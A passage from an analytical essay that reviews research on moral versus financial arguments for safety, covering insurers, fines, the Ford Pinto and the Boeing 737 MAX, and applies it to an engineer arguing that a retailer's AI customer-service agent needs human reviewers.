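| Executives who did not | $123,600 | $139,556 |

Only the people who already favoured sacrificing profit spent significantly more when the question was about trees. The evidence for this is thin among the students, because the difference just passed a one-sided test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction, and would have failed the stricter two-sided test. The executives' result was clearer, but it rests on 24 people. The other 52 executives did not respond detectably to the unit, which gives the engineer little reason to expect that changing the unit will convert a sceptic.

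Church and colleagues asked another group of sympathetic students to fill in both the number of dollars and the number of trees. They invested $711 on average, almost the same as students who had seen only trees. A further group decided in "credits", a neutral internal currency, and invested $593, not significantly different from the dollar group. Church and colleagues conclude that mentioning trees strengthened a motive to invest and that mentioning dollars did not weaken one. With only about 20 students in each group, they could easily have missed a modest effect of mentioning dollars.

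If this carries over to safety, the engineer can keep her dollar figures as long as she also mentions the people affected. She could write on her slide that a leak would cost $10 million and expose the order histories of 400,000 customers.

### How a price can displace a duty

Rode and colleagues suspect that talk of profit crowded out a motive their participants already had. The best-known evidence that money can do this comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) recorded how often parents at ten private centres collected their children late over 20 weeks in 1998. Six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of ten shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of ten minutes or more at the start of the fifth week, and dropped it at the start of the seventeenth. The averages below come from the figures for each centre.

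| Late collections per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, with the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The usual explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, and that the fine turned the teacher's time into a service they could buy. The service was also cheap compared with a babysitter, who earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour in Israel.

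Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. The contract with the parents did not specify a penalty for lateness, so they may have feared something serious, such as the centre refusing to keep their child. They then learned from the fine that ten shekels was the worst they could expect. This would also explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, because the parents still had no reason to fear anything worse.

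An engineer's safety memo could give a retailer's lawyers the same kind of information. They may start with a vague fear of what a court would do to a company whose AI agent misleads customers, then learn from the memo how little Air Canada had to pay. The engineer would do better to lead with the much larger fines that the British regulator can impose.

In two of the three studies in Tenbrunsel and Messick's *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (1999), people cooperated less under weak sanctions than under no sanctions. A common interpretation is that a penalty makes people ask whether cooperating is worth the money instead of whether it is right, and that when the penalty is small, they decide it isn't worth the money.

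Fines do not always have this effect. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Late collections fell by almost 40%, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. They point to several differences from Haifa. The town consulted parents first and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The study could not show which of these differences mattered. It also had no centres without the fine for comparison, so it could not rule out that lateness would have fallen anyway.

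A business case would have failed in Asnières, because late parents cost the town only about 9,000 euros in 2012, out of a budget of 127 million. The mayor instead told the council about a parent who arrived an hour late, without apologising, after someone had seen him out shopping. The town then enforced its rule with a financial penalty, though it had adopted the rule mainly for reasons other than money.

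A survey also failed to reproduce the Haifa result. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to people online. Those who read about a fine expected to be late less often, and they did not show the change in moral attitudes that the usual explanation requires. The parents in Haifa might have made the same prediction about themselves, so the survey does not refute the finding about their actual behavior. Together, these studies suggest that a small, fixed penalty can displace a sense of duty, but not that any mention of money will.

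### What a reason reveals about the person giving it

The engineer also has to consider how her argument will make her look to colleagues and the retailer look to the public. Van Zant and Moore asked 252 people about a chief executive who wanted to give employees free healthy meals. Some read that the meals were for the employees' well-being, and others that they would get employees to work longer hours and take fewer sick days. The first group supported the plan more and thought better of the chief executive, as the Association for Psychological Science's *CEOs Perceived as Moral Rally More Support* reports. Jurors can also think worse of a company that has put a price on lives.

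In another experiment, with 251 people, the researchers described the chief executive as either kind or cruel. Participants were willing to support the kind executive's plan whichever reason the company gave. In *Leaders’ Use of Moral Justifications Increases Policy Support*, Van Zant and Moore add that people cared more about a leader's perceived private motives than about the leader's public position. Moral language therefore seems to help mainly as evidence of good character. A colleague who already trusts the engineer will probably not think less of her for making a financial argument.

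In the last experiment, a chief executive promised employees a raise, either because it was fair or because it would keep them productive, then cancelled it when the company ran into economic trouble. People were more forgiving if the original reason had been fairness. This result is less encouraging for the public, because a retailer that promised careful supervision of its agent "because our customers deserve it" might likewise be forgiven more easily for dismissing the reviewers.

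### From good causes to risky products

An obvious objection to applying this research to AI is that a faulty AI agent can cause a retailer legal and operational problems, whereas declining to plant trees breaks no law and loses the retailer nothing it has paid for. If the agent misstates the returns policy, the retailer may be breaking consumer law and has bought a product that does its job badly. Its lawyers and head of operations need to know this however they feel about customers. The poor response of some professionals to a video about the profits from sustainability is not a good reason to keep it from them.

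The research is more relevant to harms that the retailer could lawfully or profitably ignore, such as the harm to the customer who gives up on returning her faulty kettle. In these cases the engineer is asking the company to help other people at its own expense, which is much closer to what participants were asked to do in the experiments.

Another difficulty is that most participants only rated an argument or said what they would do. Church's students gave up real money, but never more than $10. The parents in Haifa and Asnières changed their behaviour, but they were individuals facing small fines. Nobody in these studies had to choose or reject a supplier, or get a decision past the other people involved in a large company's purchase. A head of operations who agrees with the engineer on moral grounds may still have to defend the reviewers at a budget meeting that she does not attend. A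 dollar figure would probably help him more there than the guilt he felt when she spoke to him.

Rode and colleagues recommend using both arguments and being open about any conflict between profit and sustainability. They did not test a combined message. The closest evidence comes from the students who saw both dollars and trees, and it suggests that sympathetic managers, at least, would not be put off by the money. The engineer could follow this advice by telling her colleagues that the reviewers pay for themselves if the retailer bears the full cost of a leak, admitting that they don't if customers bear most of it, and asking the retailer to hire them anyway.

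## When have insurers and buyers made dangerous work safer?

The retailer's engineer can only ask the retailer to hire reviewers. An insurer has more power because it can refuse to cover a business that lacks a safeguard. People who expect insurers to make AI safer usually point to older industries. CSIS calls insurance "one of the most effective safety regulators the United States has", but law professors disagree about whether the history justifies that much confidence.

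Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers can make their customers safer. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer saves money on every accident it prevents. It also sees thousands of claims, so it often knows better than its customers which precautions work. If a precaution costs a factory $100 a year and cuts its expected claims by $300, the insurer can require it and lower the premium by $200, leaving both $100 better off. They list eleven techniques insurers can use to reduce risk. Before an accident, for example, insurers can charge careful customers less, turn others away, coach them, write safety codes, pay for research or lobby for stricter laws. After an accident, they can refuse to pay a customer who lied on the application.

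Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think the benefits are usually much smaller, because insurance first makes customers less careful. For example, a factory might have 10 accidents a year without insurance, 14 with an unconditional policy, and 11 with a policy that requires precautions. The insurer can say that its precautions prevent three accidents a year, but the workers would be better off if the factory had no insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz call this damage control. According to Trout (2025) in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, they even regard a deductible as a gap in insurance rather than a safety measure. Trout replies that a small deductible can change behaviour a good deal.

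A case supports Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument only if insurance led to less harm than there would have been without it. Steam boilers are probably their best example.

### Steam boilers

In 1880, 170 steam boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. The figures came from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866 as the country's first boiler insurer. Hartford inspected its customers' boilers and paid for the damage if one exploded anyway.

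Boiler inspections began before boiler insurance. According to the Science Museum Group, a group in Manchester, England, began sending engineers in the 1850s to examine the boilers of members who paid a subscription, but at first it did not pay for explosions. Munich Re, the reinsurer that now owns Hartford, traces the American company to a discussion club whose members thought insurance would give owners a reason to have their boilers inspected and would guarantee the quality of the inspections. If Hartford's inspector passed a bad boiler and it exploded, Hartford had to pay for the damage.

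Fitch reports in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for actuaries from about 1916, that boiler insurers spent about half of their premiums on inspection. Fitch warned that insurers that cut back on inspections risked a large rise in claims. In 1915 inspectors found 178,992 defects, including 1,489 overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge. They classed 22,077 of the defects as dangerous. Nobody knows how many of those would have led to an explosion, but if even one in 100 would have, the inspectors prevented about 220 explosions that year, more than the whole country recorded in 1880.

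These inspections did more than undo carelessness that insurance had caused. A factory owner already had strong reasons to prevent an explosion, but he needed an inspector to find corrosion inside the boiler and judge how serious it was.

Hartford's early policies covered boilers, machinery and buildings. Later policies also covered the owner's liability for deaths and injuries. Workers benefited even from the early policies, because an explosion that killed them would usually wreck insured property too, so an insurer could protect them without putting a price on their lives. A customer injured by a faulty kettle has no such protection, because the injury doesn't damage the manufacturer's property.

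Even with boilers, insurers' and workers' interests did not match exactly. Fitch noted that sawmill boilers exploded more often than those of street railways and power companies, but that the railways and power companies caused insurers above-average losses. An insurer trying to reduce its payouts might have sent its best inspectors to the power stations and left more sawmill workers in danger.

The national figures don't show a fall in explosions during Hartford's first two decades. *Steam*, a boiler maker's handbook, gives 198 explosions for 1887 and says the yearly average over the previous ten years was about the same as the totals for 1880 and 1887. American industry was growing, so the risk per boiler may have fallen while the total stayed level, but the handbook doesn't give the number of boilers. It also says many explosions went unrecorded.

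Hartford's own customers seem to have had few accidents. In April 1869 it reported slight damage to one of the 2,500 boilers in its care over a month, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. However, owners who paid for inspections were probably already more careful than average, and Hartford could refuse to insure a boiler it thought dangerous. Insured boilers might therefore have exploded less often even if the inspections had no effect.

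Inspection also could not find every defect. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion*, an article in Hartford's magazine of April 1905, describes a boiler at a Massachusetts shoe factory that inspectors had examined since 1891. Hartford's inspector pronounced it perfectly safe in December 1904. The following March, it exploded a day after the staff put it back into service. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. The probable cause was a crack hidden where two plates overlapped. Hartford had a reason to call the crack undetectable, but two state inspectors and three from insurance companies also told the inquest that no known test could have found it.

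The district attorney blamed whoever designed that type of boiler. An inspector can reject a worn boiler but can't redesign a new one, and the retailer is in a similar position with the AI model inside its agent. According to the New England Historical Society, the Brockton disaster led to stricter laws and a national safety code for boilers.

Most locomotive boilers had no insurance, so they offer a rough comparison. They exploded often, sometimes wrecking the engine, the track and nearby buildings. A few years before Fitch wrote, federal regulators began to require approval of how companies designed, built and inspected them. Fitch saw a noticeable drop in explosions within a year or two. That is a short period, and Fitch gives no numbers, but the drop suggests that inspection could work with a regulator in the insurer's place, and that Hartford's achievement was selling inspections where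 no law required them.

### Factory fires

Mill owners in New England insured one another against fire by forming mutual insurers, which are companies owned by their policyholders. These mutuals required every member to have sprinklers and sound construction. A fire in one mill cost all the other members money. An insurer owned by outside shareholders might cover a dangerous mill if the premium were high enough, but the members of a mutual would be paying that premium to themselves. They also ran mills, so they could recognize a dangerous one. Trout finds mutuals particularly good at limiting moral hazard.

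The mill owners are the closest example in this history of buyers making their own work safer. They didn't have to persuade a separate company to care about fire or guess whether a safeguard would earn a discount. It is harder to tell how many fires they prevented, because a mutual that admits only well-built mills will have fewer fires than other insurers even if its rules never lead anyone to install a sprinkler. The best evidence would be a comparison between mills that installed sprinklers in order to join and similar mills that did not.

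A mutual's rules also bind only its members, and a member's mill can catch fire from a building next door. In 1896 fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association, which writes model safety codes for buildings. The codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them. CSIS says governments almost always do, because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its code and set prices accordingly. Once adopted, the code also applies to owners who would rather have paid a higher premium and to those without insurance.

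Both sides of the dispute can cite these codes as evidence. Ben-Shahar and Logue include influencing government among their eleven techniques, and Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, count engagement with public regulators among seven ways that liability insurers act as regulators. Insurers supplied the expertise and a financial reason to adopt the rules. But a government had to make the rules compulsory, so the codes are weak evidence that insurance can replace regulation.

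The factory in Brockton had automatic sprinklers, and its fire insurers charged it a fairly low rate. When the boiler exploded, the falling building broke the sprinkler pipes, and the fire spread unchecked. The fire insurers seem to have judged the risk of ordinary fires sensibly, but their main safeguard depended on a boiler, covered by another insurer, not exploding. The retailer could have the same problem if one insurer asks how its agent protects data, another asks how it handles refunds, and neither asks whether a single fault could cause both kinds of loss.

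### Anaesthesia

Fatal accidents under anaesthesia were too rare for most hospitals to learn much from their own. At the 1970s rate of one death in 10,000 patients, a hospital that gave 10,000 anaesthetics a year would have had about one death, perhaps from a different cause each year. A hundred such hospitals would have had about 100, enough to reveal a pattern. Malpractice insurers already had records from many hospitals because they paid the claims.

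When American doctors and insurers studied these claims together in the 1980s, they found patients whose breathing had failed without anyone noticing in time. New professional standards then required staff to monitor patients more closely. Trout and colleagues reported that death rates fell tenfold between the 1970s and the 1990s, and that doctors who adopted the recommended practices paid lower premiums.

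We can't credit the standards with all of the improvement, because hospitals were buying better monitors in the same period. A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the finger, estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, which can show within a few breaths that a tube is in the wrong place. These devices could have saved patients even in hospitals that hadn't adopted the standards, and an attentive doctor could have followed much of the standards' advice without them. Since the standards and the devices spread together, comparing death rates in the 1970s and the 1990s can't separate their effects. That would require data from hospitals that adopted the standards before they bought the devices, or bought the devices without adopting the standards.

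The lower premiums show that insurers expected fewer or cheaper claims from doctors who followed the standards, but not that the standards were the reason. Those doctors may have had better equipment or already been more careful. The discount may still have improved safety if it persuaded hospitals to buy monitors sooner.

Insurers' clearest contribution was information. This supports Ben-Shahar and Logue's point that claims files can teach people how to prevent accidents, but it also depended on people noticing the harm, and many AI failures go unnoticed. When a healthy patient dies during a routine operation, the family knows that something has gone wrong and may well sue. A customer who believes an AI system's false statement about her right to a refund never makes a claim, so there is no file to study.

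### Injuries at work

Before the 1910s, an injured American worker generally had to show that the employer had been negligent to be compensated. The economic historian Fishback describes how most states replaced this rule between 1911 and 1920 with workers' compensation, under which the employer provides for medical treatment and pays up to about two-thirds of lost wages. According to *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, the change raised the share of payroll that went to accident victims by 75% to 200%. Many people expected employers to respond by making work safer.

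The incentive is strongest when the employer's premium depends on its own claims record, a practice called experience rating. In a shorter version of their argument written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Ben-Shahar and Logue cite evidence that experience rating has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms.

A small firm's record contains too little information for experience rating to work well. Suppose that 2% of workers at a safe firm and 4% of workers at a dangerous one are injured each year. With 20 workers each, the safe firm has a 67% chance of a year without injuries, and the dangerous firm has a 44% chance, so an insurer that saw one injury-free year could easily mistake one firm for the other. With 5,000 workers each, the firms would have about 100 and 200 injuries, and the insurer would almost certainly notice the difference. A small retailer that has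 used an AI agent for a year without a serious incident has the same difficulty proving that it deserves a discount.

The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that workers' compensation substantially reduces deaths at work. Every state now has such a system, so they couldn't compare states with and without one and instead inferred its effect from differences in the benefits workers could receive. This makes the estimate less certain than a direct comparison would be, but it is still the best statistical evidence in any of these industries that making someone pay for accidents prevents them.

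Workers' compensation is weaker evidence for the power of insurers, because the law made employers responsible for injuries and required them to buy insurance. Insurers then set a premium for covering that responsibility. If the law had left the cost of injuries with the workers, an employer's insurer would have had no financial reason to care whether a machine had a guard.

The employer also has to be able to prevent the accident. A factory manager can put a guard on a machine and see that it stays there. In American coal mines around 1900, miners worked in separate rooms where managers could not easily supervise them, and most were paid by the ton. A higher premium would have given the mine owner a reason to want more roof timbers, but the miner would still have lost money by stopping to install them.

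A worse problem is that experience rating measures claims rather than injuries. A firm can reduce its claims by preventing accidents, or by discouraging injured workers from reporting them. For example, it can promise a team a bonus for a month without accidents, so that a worker who reports a sprained wrist loses the whole team its bonus. The insurer then lowers the premium because claims have fallen, even though the work is no safer.

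Trout points out the same gap between liability and harm in other kinds of insurance. He cites research that found that insurers covering employers against discrimination lawsuits mostly coached them in how to avoid being sued rather than how to run a fairer workplace.

Deaths are a better test than sprained wrists because they are much harder to hide. *Workplace Safety Policy* (2000) reports that 6,218 American workers died in accidents on the job in 1997, and that about 1.8 million were hurt badly enough to miss at least a day of work. A firm could report fewer of these injuries by persuading injured workers to come in and sit at a desk. Similarly, the retailer could use an agent that makes complaints harder to file, and an insurer that based its premium on complaints would then charge it less.

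### Why insurers often ask for little

Home insurance offers a recent sign that insurers can be reluctant to reward safety. In October 2022, California began enforcing a rule that requires home insurers to give discounts for protecting a property against wildfire. Schwarcz (2026) reports in *Collective Coverage* that only 14 of 102 insurers gave them in August 2023. Many of the discounts are also tiny. State Farm offered 0.1% for fire-resistant windows, or $3 on a $3,000 premium.

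Part of the difficulty is checking that customers have taken precautions. The insurer Farmers estimated that even homeowners in high-risk areas who took every recommended measure would save only $42 to $75 a year. It initially proposed to charge them about $125 every three years for inspections, or almost $42 a year, which would have cancelled the smallest discount. Regulators made Farmers pay for the inspections itself. Hartford could spend half its premiums on inspectors because inspection was much of what its customers were buying. Cyber insurers, who sell cover against hacking and data loss, have also had trouble verifying what their customers do.

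Schwarcz also blames policies that last only a year. If an insurer rewards an owner for installing a roof that will prevent damage for 20 years, it may lose her to a competitor when the policy ends, and the competitor will get most of the benefit. Some of the best protection, such as clearing brush around a whole town, is more than any one homeowner can do, and insurers that sell to one household at a time have little reason to organise it.

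Florida's insurers offer substantial discounts to homeowners who strengthen their houses against wind. Schwarcz recounts that the state required these discounts, and that its regulator ordered insurers to increase them after finding the first ones too small. The discounts are therefore a poor example of private regulation, although Ben-Shahar and Logue use them as one.

The larger discounts still did little to make Florida's houses stronger. About 20% of homeowners had an inspection to claim one, but only around 2% did any strengthening. Most of the others who had an inspection received discounts for a suitable roof or fasteners they already had. The number of discounts was therefore a misleading measure of the policy's success.

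Alabama did better by combining large compulsory discounts with grants for the building work. In a study of thousands of insurance claims, houses that met its standard had 55–74% fewer claims than similar houses, and the damage was less severe. The study estimated that insurers' payouts for wind damage might have been 75% lower if every house in the affected area had met the standard. An insurer research group developed the standard, so Ben-Shahar and Logue are right that insurers can find out what makes a building safer. But Alabama had to pass a law before its insurers would reliably reward people for meeting the standard.

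## When have cost arguments failed safety or worked against it?

Cost has sometimes given car and aircraft manufacturers a reason to leave out a safeguard or to argue that nobody needed it.

### Ford's 1956 safety campaign

In September 1955 Ford began advertising its new models as safer than other cars. Every 1956 Ford had stronger door latches and a steering wheel that gave way slowly in a crash, and buyers could pay extra for seat belts and a padded dashboard. Ford dropped the theme within about six months, and Chevrolet outsold Ford that year. Many people in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell", according to *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, The Henry Ford museum's note on one of the advertisements.

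Ronan (1979) checked the saying against the sales record in *Seat Belts*, a study for the American road safety regulator, and rejected it. Ford's share of new car registrations rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while General Motors, which owned Chevrolet, stayed at 50.8%. Sales fell by about a quarter both at Ford and across the industry.

The yearly figures can't show whether advertising safety hurt Ford's sales, because they combine months with the campaign and months without it. Ford's managers ordered new advertisements in late January, and these appeared in March. Around February, Ford's share was about 27% and General Motors' was 53.5%, so Ford's gain seems to have come after it stopped advertising safety. But Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year and Ford had hardly changed its own, which may explain Ford's poor start.

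Orders for the optional equipment are better evidence, because buyers had to pay for it separately. Ford reported that 45% of buyers ordered the padding and one in seven ordered belts, though Ronan also gives a lower figure of 11.2% for belts. In their first years as options, automatic transmission was ordered by 25% of buyers and power steering by 4%. Robert McNamara, who ran the campaign, told Congress that belts ran short because Ford suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers that had been making about 50 a month.

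Belts therefore sold well for a new option, but at least six in seven buyers still went without them. Ford had considered the cost of making belts standard, which would have come to $37.5 million for 1.5 million cars, at $5 a belt and five belts a car. Most customers did not yet understand belts. Many drivers thought they would be safer if a crash threw them clear of the car, although researchers at Cornell University had found that ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Customers who wanted belts could not tell good ones from bad. When the product-testing group Consumers Union tested 39 brands in 1956, two-thirds failed.

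A retailer choosing between two AI agents may be unable to tell which one is less likely to leak data. If so, it has little reason to pay more for the safer one, and it will then look from the safer developer's sales as though customers don't care about safety.

Ronan's estimate that Ford's retreat caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths by delaying seat belts ten years is much too high. Ford estimated that belts in every vehicle would save 20,000 lives a year, and Ronan multiplies that by ten, as if every car on the road would have had belts in 1956 and everyone would have worn them. But the saying plausibly did harm, because it gave executives a commercial reason not to try again.

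### Airbags

Airbags also sold badly at first. General Motors offered them on some of its larger cars from 1974 to 1976 and sold only about 10,000. As with belts, carmakers could cite low sales as a reason not to install airbags, even though those sales were weak evidence of what buyers would want if they understood the product.

Car insurers paid for many of the injuries that airbags could prevent, so they had a financial reason to want airbags in more cars. They made the most progress by going to court. In 1981 the road safety regulator cancelled a rule that would have required new cars to protect people automatically, with either airbags or belts that fastened themselves. State Farm and other insurers challenged the decision. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the regulator had acted unlawfully, partly because it had not considered simply requiring airbags.

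The insurers' motive was money, but they won with a legal argument about how a regulator must make decisions. Their victory made the regulator reconsider, though it did not directly put airbags in cars. In 1984 the regulator issued a new rule that phased in automatic protection from the 1987 model year.

In the mid-1980s, the American government also ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags for its own fleet. Americans were buying roughly ten million cars a year, so the order was too small to make airbags much cheaper. It probably mattered because it guaranteed Ford a sale and provided experience with airbags in ordinary driving, at a time when carmakers still questioned whether they were practical.

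Carmakers could still satisfy the 1984 rule with automatic belts. In 1991 Congress removed that choice by requiring airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year. Some manufacturers had already made driver's airbags standard, so many buyers would have had them anyway. The mandate also covered people who would never have paid for an airbag, and passengers, who usually don't choose the car. The lawsuit and the fleet order may have led to the mandate sooner, but we can't tell how much sooner.

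### The Ford memo

The best-known cost argument against safety is a 1973 Ford memo. It compared the cost of reducing fuel leaks when cars rolled over with the value of preventing the deaths, injuries and damage they caused. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces the figures.

| Loss prevented | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
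| Serious burn injuries | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All losses | | | $49.5 million |

The change would cost $11 a vehicle on 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks:

12,500,000 × $11 = $137.5 million

By this calculation, the change would cost $88 million more than it was worth. That result depends heavily on the cost per vehicle and the value placed on each death. The change would have been worth making if it had cost less than $3.96 a vehicle, or if Ford had valued each death at more than about $689,000 and kept the other values the same.

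The Ford Pinto was a small car whose fuel tank could burst when another car hit it from behind. According to Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), Ford waited eight years to make the car safer because its cost-benefit analysis "said it wasn't profitable to make the changes sooner".

The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected this account in his 1991 article *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. The blog Overlawyered, which is critical of lawsuits, calls the article the best resource on the subject (*Posts Tagged ‘Ford’*). Ford had prepared the memo for the road safety regulator, which was considering a new rule. The memo's figure of 12.5 million vehicles covered the whole American industry. The fires it considered followed rollovers, while the Pinto's problem was with rear-end collisions. The memo was also written in 1973, so it could not have guided the design of a car that Ford was already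 selling in 1971.

In the memo, Ford estimated what the deaths and injuries would cost society, not what it would have to pay in lawsuits, and it used a value for a life that the regulator had published. Deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost requires a calculation of this kind. A critic can reasonably say that $200,000 was too little for a life, or that a carmaker should not choose the figures, but the memo doesn't show that Ford decided to let Pinto drivers burn to save $11 a car.

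### What Ford saved on the Pinto

The California Court of Appeal's decision in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) provides better evidence about the Pinto. In May 1972 Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a freeway, another car hit it from behind, and it caught fire. Gray died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. The court described the facts in the way most favourable to the victims, as it had to when reviewing a verdict in their favour.

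Ford's own tests showed that the tank leaked badly in crashes at 21 miles per hour. According to the court, Ford could have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour by strengthening the rear of the car, smoothing the axle housing, improving the bumper and adding crush space, for $15.30 a car. The car that hit Gray's was travelling at 28 to 37 miles per hour. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that senior managers knew of the danger and went ahead to save money. The court also cited an April 1971 report in which Ford's engineers set out the savings from postponing changes to the fuel system.

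Fitting the $15.30 package to two million Pintos would have cost about $31 million. The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and are added to compensation for the victim. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million. Including compensation for Grimshaw and Gray's family, Ford owed about $6.6 million for one crash, so five such verdicts would have cost more than the package.

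Ford's other costs included a 1978 recall of about 1.5 million cars and a later criminal trial in Indiana over another fatal fire, in which the jury acquitted the company. Richard Epstein, a law professor who opposed the prosecution, writes that publicity before the trial was so hostile that Ford had the trial moved about fifty miles away. An estimate that included all these costs might have favoured the safer design.

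A better business case might also have favoured the design Ford chose, and so might not have saved Gray. In 1971 a careful forecaster would probably not have predicted a $125 million verdict or a national scandal. Many injured people never sue, and others settle for much less than Grimshaw won. When Gray chose the car, she could not have seen the bolts that threatened its fuel tank, and Grimshaw had not chosen the car.

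### How jurors react to a cost analysis

If a company does include lawsuits in its calculations, those calculations can make the lawsuits more expensive. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers in a Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns. According to *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000), the jury did so partly because the company had compared the risk of such fires with the cost of changing the design. The trial judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

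Viscusi tested whether jurors generally react this way. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service read about a car accident, and in some versions the manufacturer had analysed the risks and costs of a safety measure beforehand. People awarded punitive damages more often when the company had done an analysis, even a sound one. They also awarded more if the company had assigned a higher value to life, as government agencies do. Viscusi thinks jurors used the company's figure as a starting point for their own. A company that values a life at $5 million instead of $1 million will buy more safeguards, but it may also pay more in damages if it declines one.

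MacCoun writes in a published reply, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, that the result should not surprise anyone after the outcry over the Pinto. MacCoun then repeats a story that Schwartz had corrected nine years earlier, that Ford rejected an $11 improvement to each Pinto because of a cost-benefit analysis. If scholars still believe the story, jurors probably do too, and a company that presents a cost analysis in court may remind them of it.

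Jurors may have objected to what the analysis showed the company knew, rather than to the arithmetic. California law allows punitive damages against a defendant that acts with "conscious disregard" of other people's safety, and a memo that estimates the number of deaths is good evidence that somebody knew of the danger.

The experiments probably exaggerate the danger to companies. Participants judged a short description, whereas the jury in Grimshaw's case sat through a six-month trial. Judges can also reduce awards, as they did for Ford and General Motors. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that a sample of state judges made fewer mistakes about risk than jurors did. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, again found that mock jurors punished companies for weighing risk against cost, but the size of the awards varied with how the analysis was presented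 at trial.

One of the tables by the retailer's engineer shows that hiring reviewers would leave the retailer $10,000 a year worse off if customers bear most of the cost of a leak. If the retailer turns down the reviewers and a leak follows, a lawyer for the customers could show that table to a jury. The retailer's lawyers might therefore ask her not to put such estimates in writing. That would hurt customers, because managers would then have to choose safeguards without comparing them.

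Her document also makes it riskier for the retailer to refuse. The reviewers break even if the retailer bears a fifth of the cost of a leak instead of a tenth, and an angry jury could easily raise its share that much. She should tell the lawyers this before they ask her to delete the table. The retailer is in a much better position if it can show a jury that it acted on her analysis.

### The Boeing 737 MAX contract

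The Pinto's manufacturer decided for itself what to save, whereas Boeing had a contract with a 737 MAX customer that rewarded it for keeping a safety cost down. An airline that buys a new aircraft also has to train its pilots, so training is part of the total cost of ownership. Simulator time is especially expensive because simulators are scarce. In January 2020 Southwest Airlines had three MAX simulators for nearly 10,000 pilots.

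In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest $1 million for each 737 MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the MAX and the previous 737 interchangeably. If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training or more than ten hours of training in total, Boeing would also pay for the extra training. These terms appear in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff put Boeing's potential bill at nearly $400 million, which seems to include 115 aircraft that Southwest had an option to buy but had not ordered.

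The contract made sense for Southwest. Boeing had said that the two aircraft were alike, and it would have to pay Southwest if they were not. Boeing could avoid paying either by making the aircraft easy for existing pilots to fly safely or by persuading the FAA that those pilots needed little training, whether or not that was true.

The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' command. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test. After a 2013 meeting, an employee wrote that if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was new, there might be a "greater certification and training impact". The committee's staff also found that Boeing left out a backup airspeed display, partly because of its cost and partly because it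 might have led to a simulator requirement.

The FAA eventually approved a computer course that took about two hours. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two MAX flights, and the pilots could not regain control. The crashes killed 346 people. In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

It is hard to say how much the Southwest contract contributed. The two most senior managers of the MAX programme told the committee's staff that they had been largely unaware of it. Boeing was also promising other airlines that they would not need simulators, so it would have had a strong reason to limit training even without Southwest's clause. But the people designing the aircraft knew about the goal of limiting training. In May 2013 one of those two managers, the chief project engineer Michael Teal, emailed colleagues a list of threats to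 that goal, which included the addition of MCAS.

The cost argument failed even as a way to save Boeing money. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a federal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS, over six times the most it could have owed Southwest. In 2011 the $1 million penalty was written in the contract, but Boeing could only guess what a crash would cost. The passengers who died were flying with Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines, which had no part in Southwest's deal.

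The retailer could make a similar mistake when it buys its AI agent. Suppose the developer says the agent needs no human reviewers, and the retailer tries to protect itself with a clause that makes the developer pay $2.40 for every check an employee has to make. The developer could then save $120,000 a year by convincing the retailer that the 50,000 checks are unnecessary, and would have a reason to play down any test that suggested otherwise. The retailer would do better to pay for the reviewers itself and charge the developer for each wrong refund that an outside examiner or the reviewers find.

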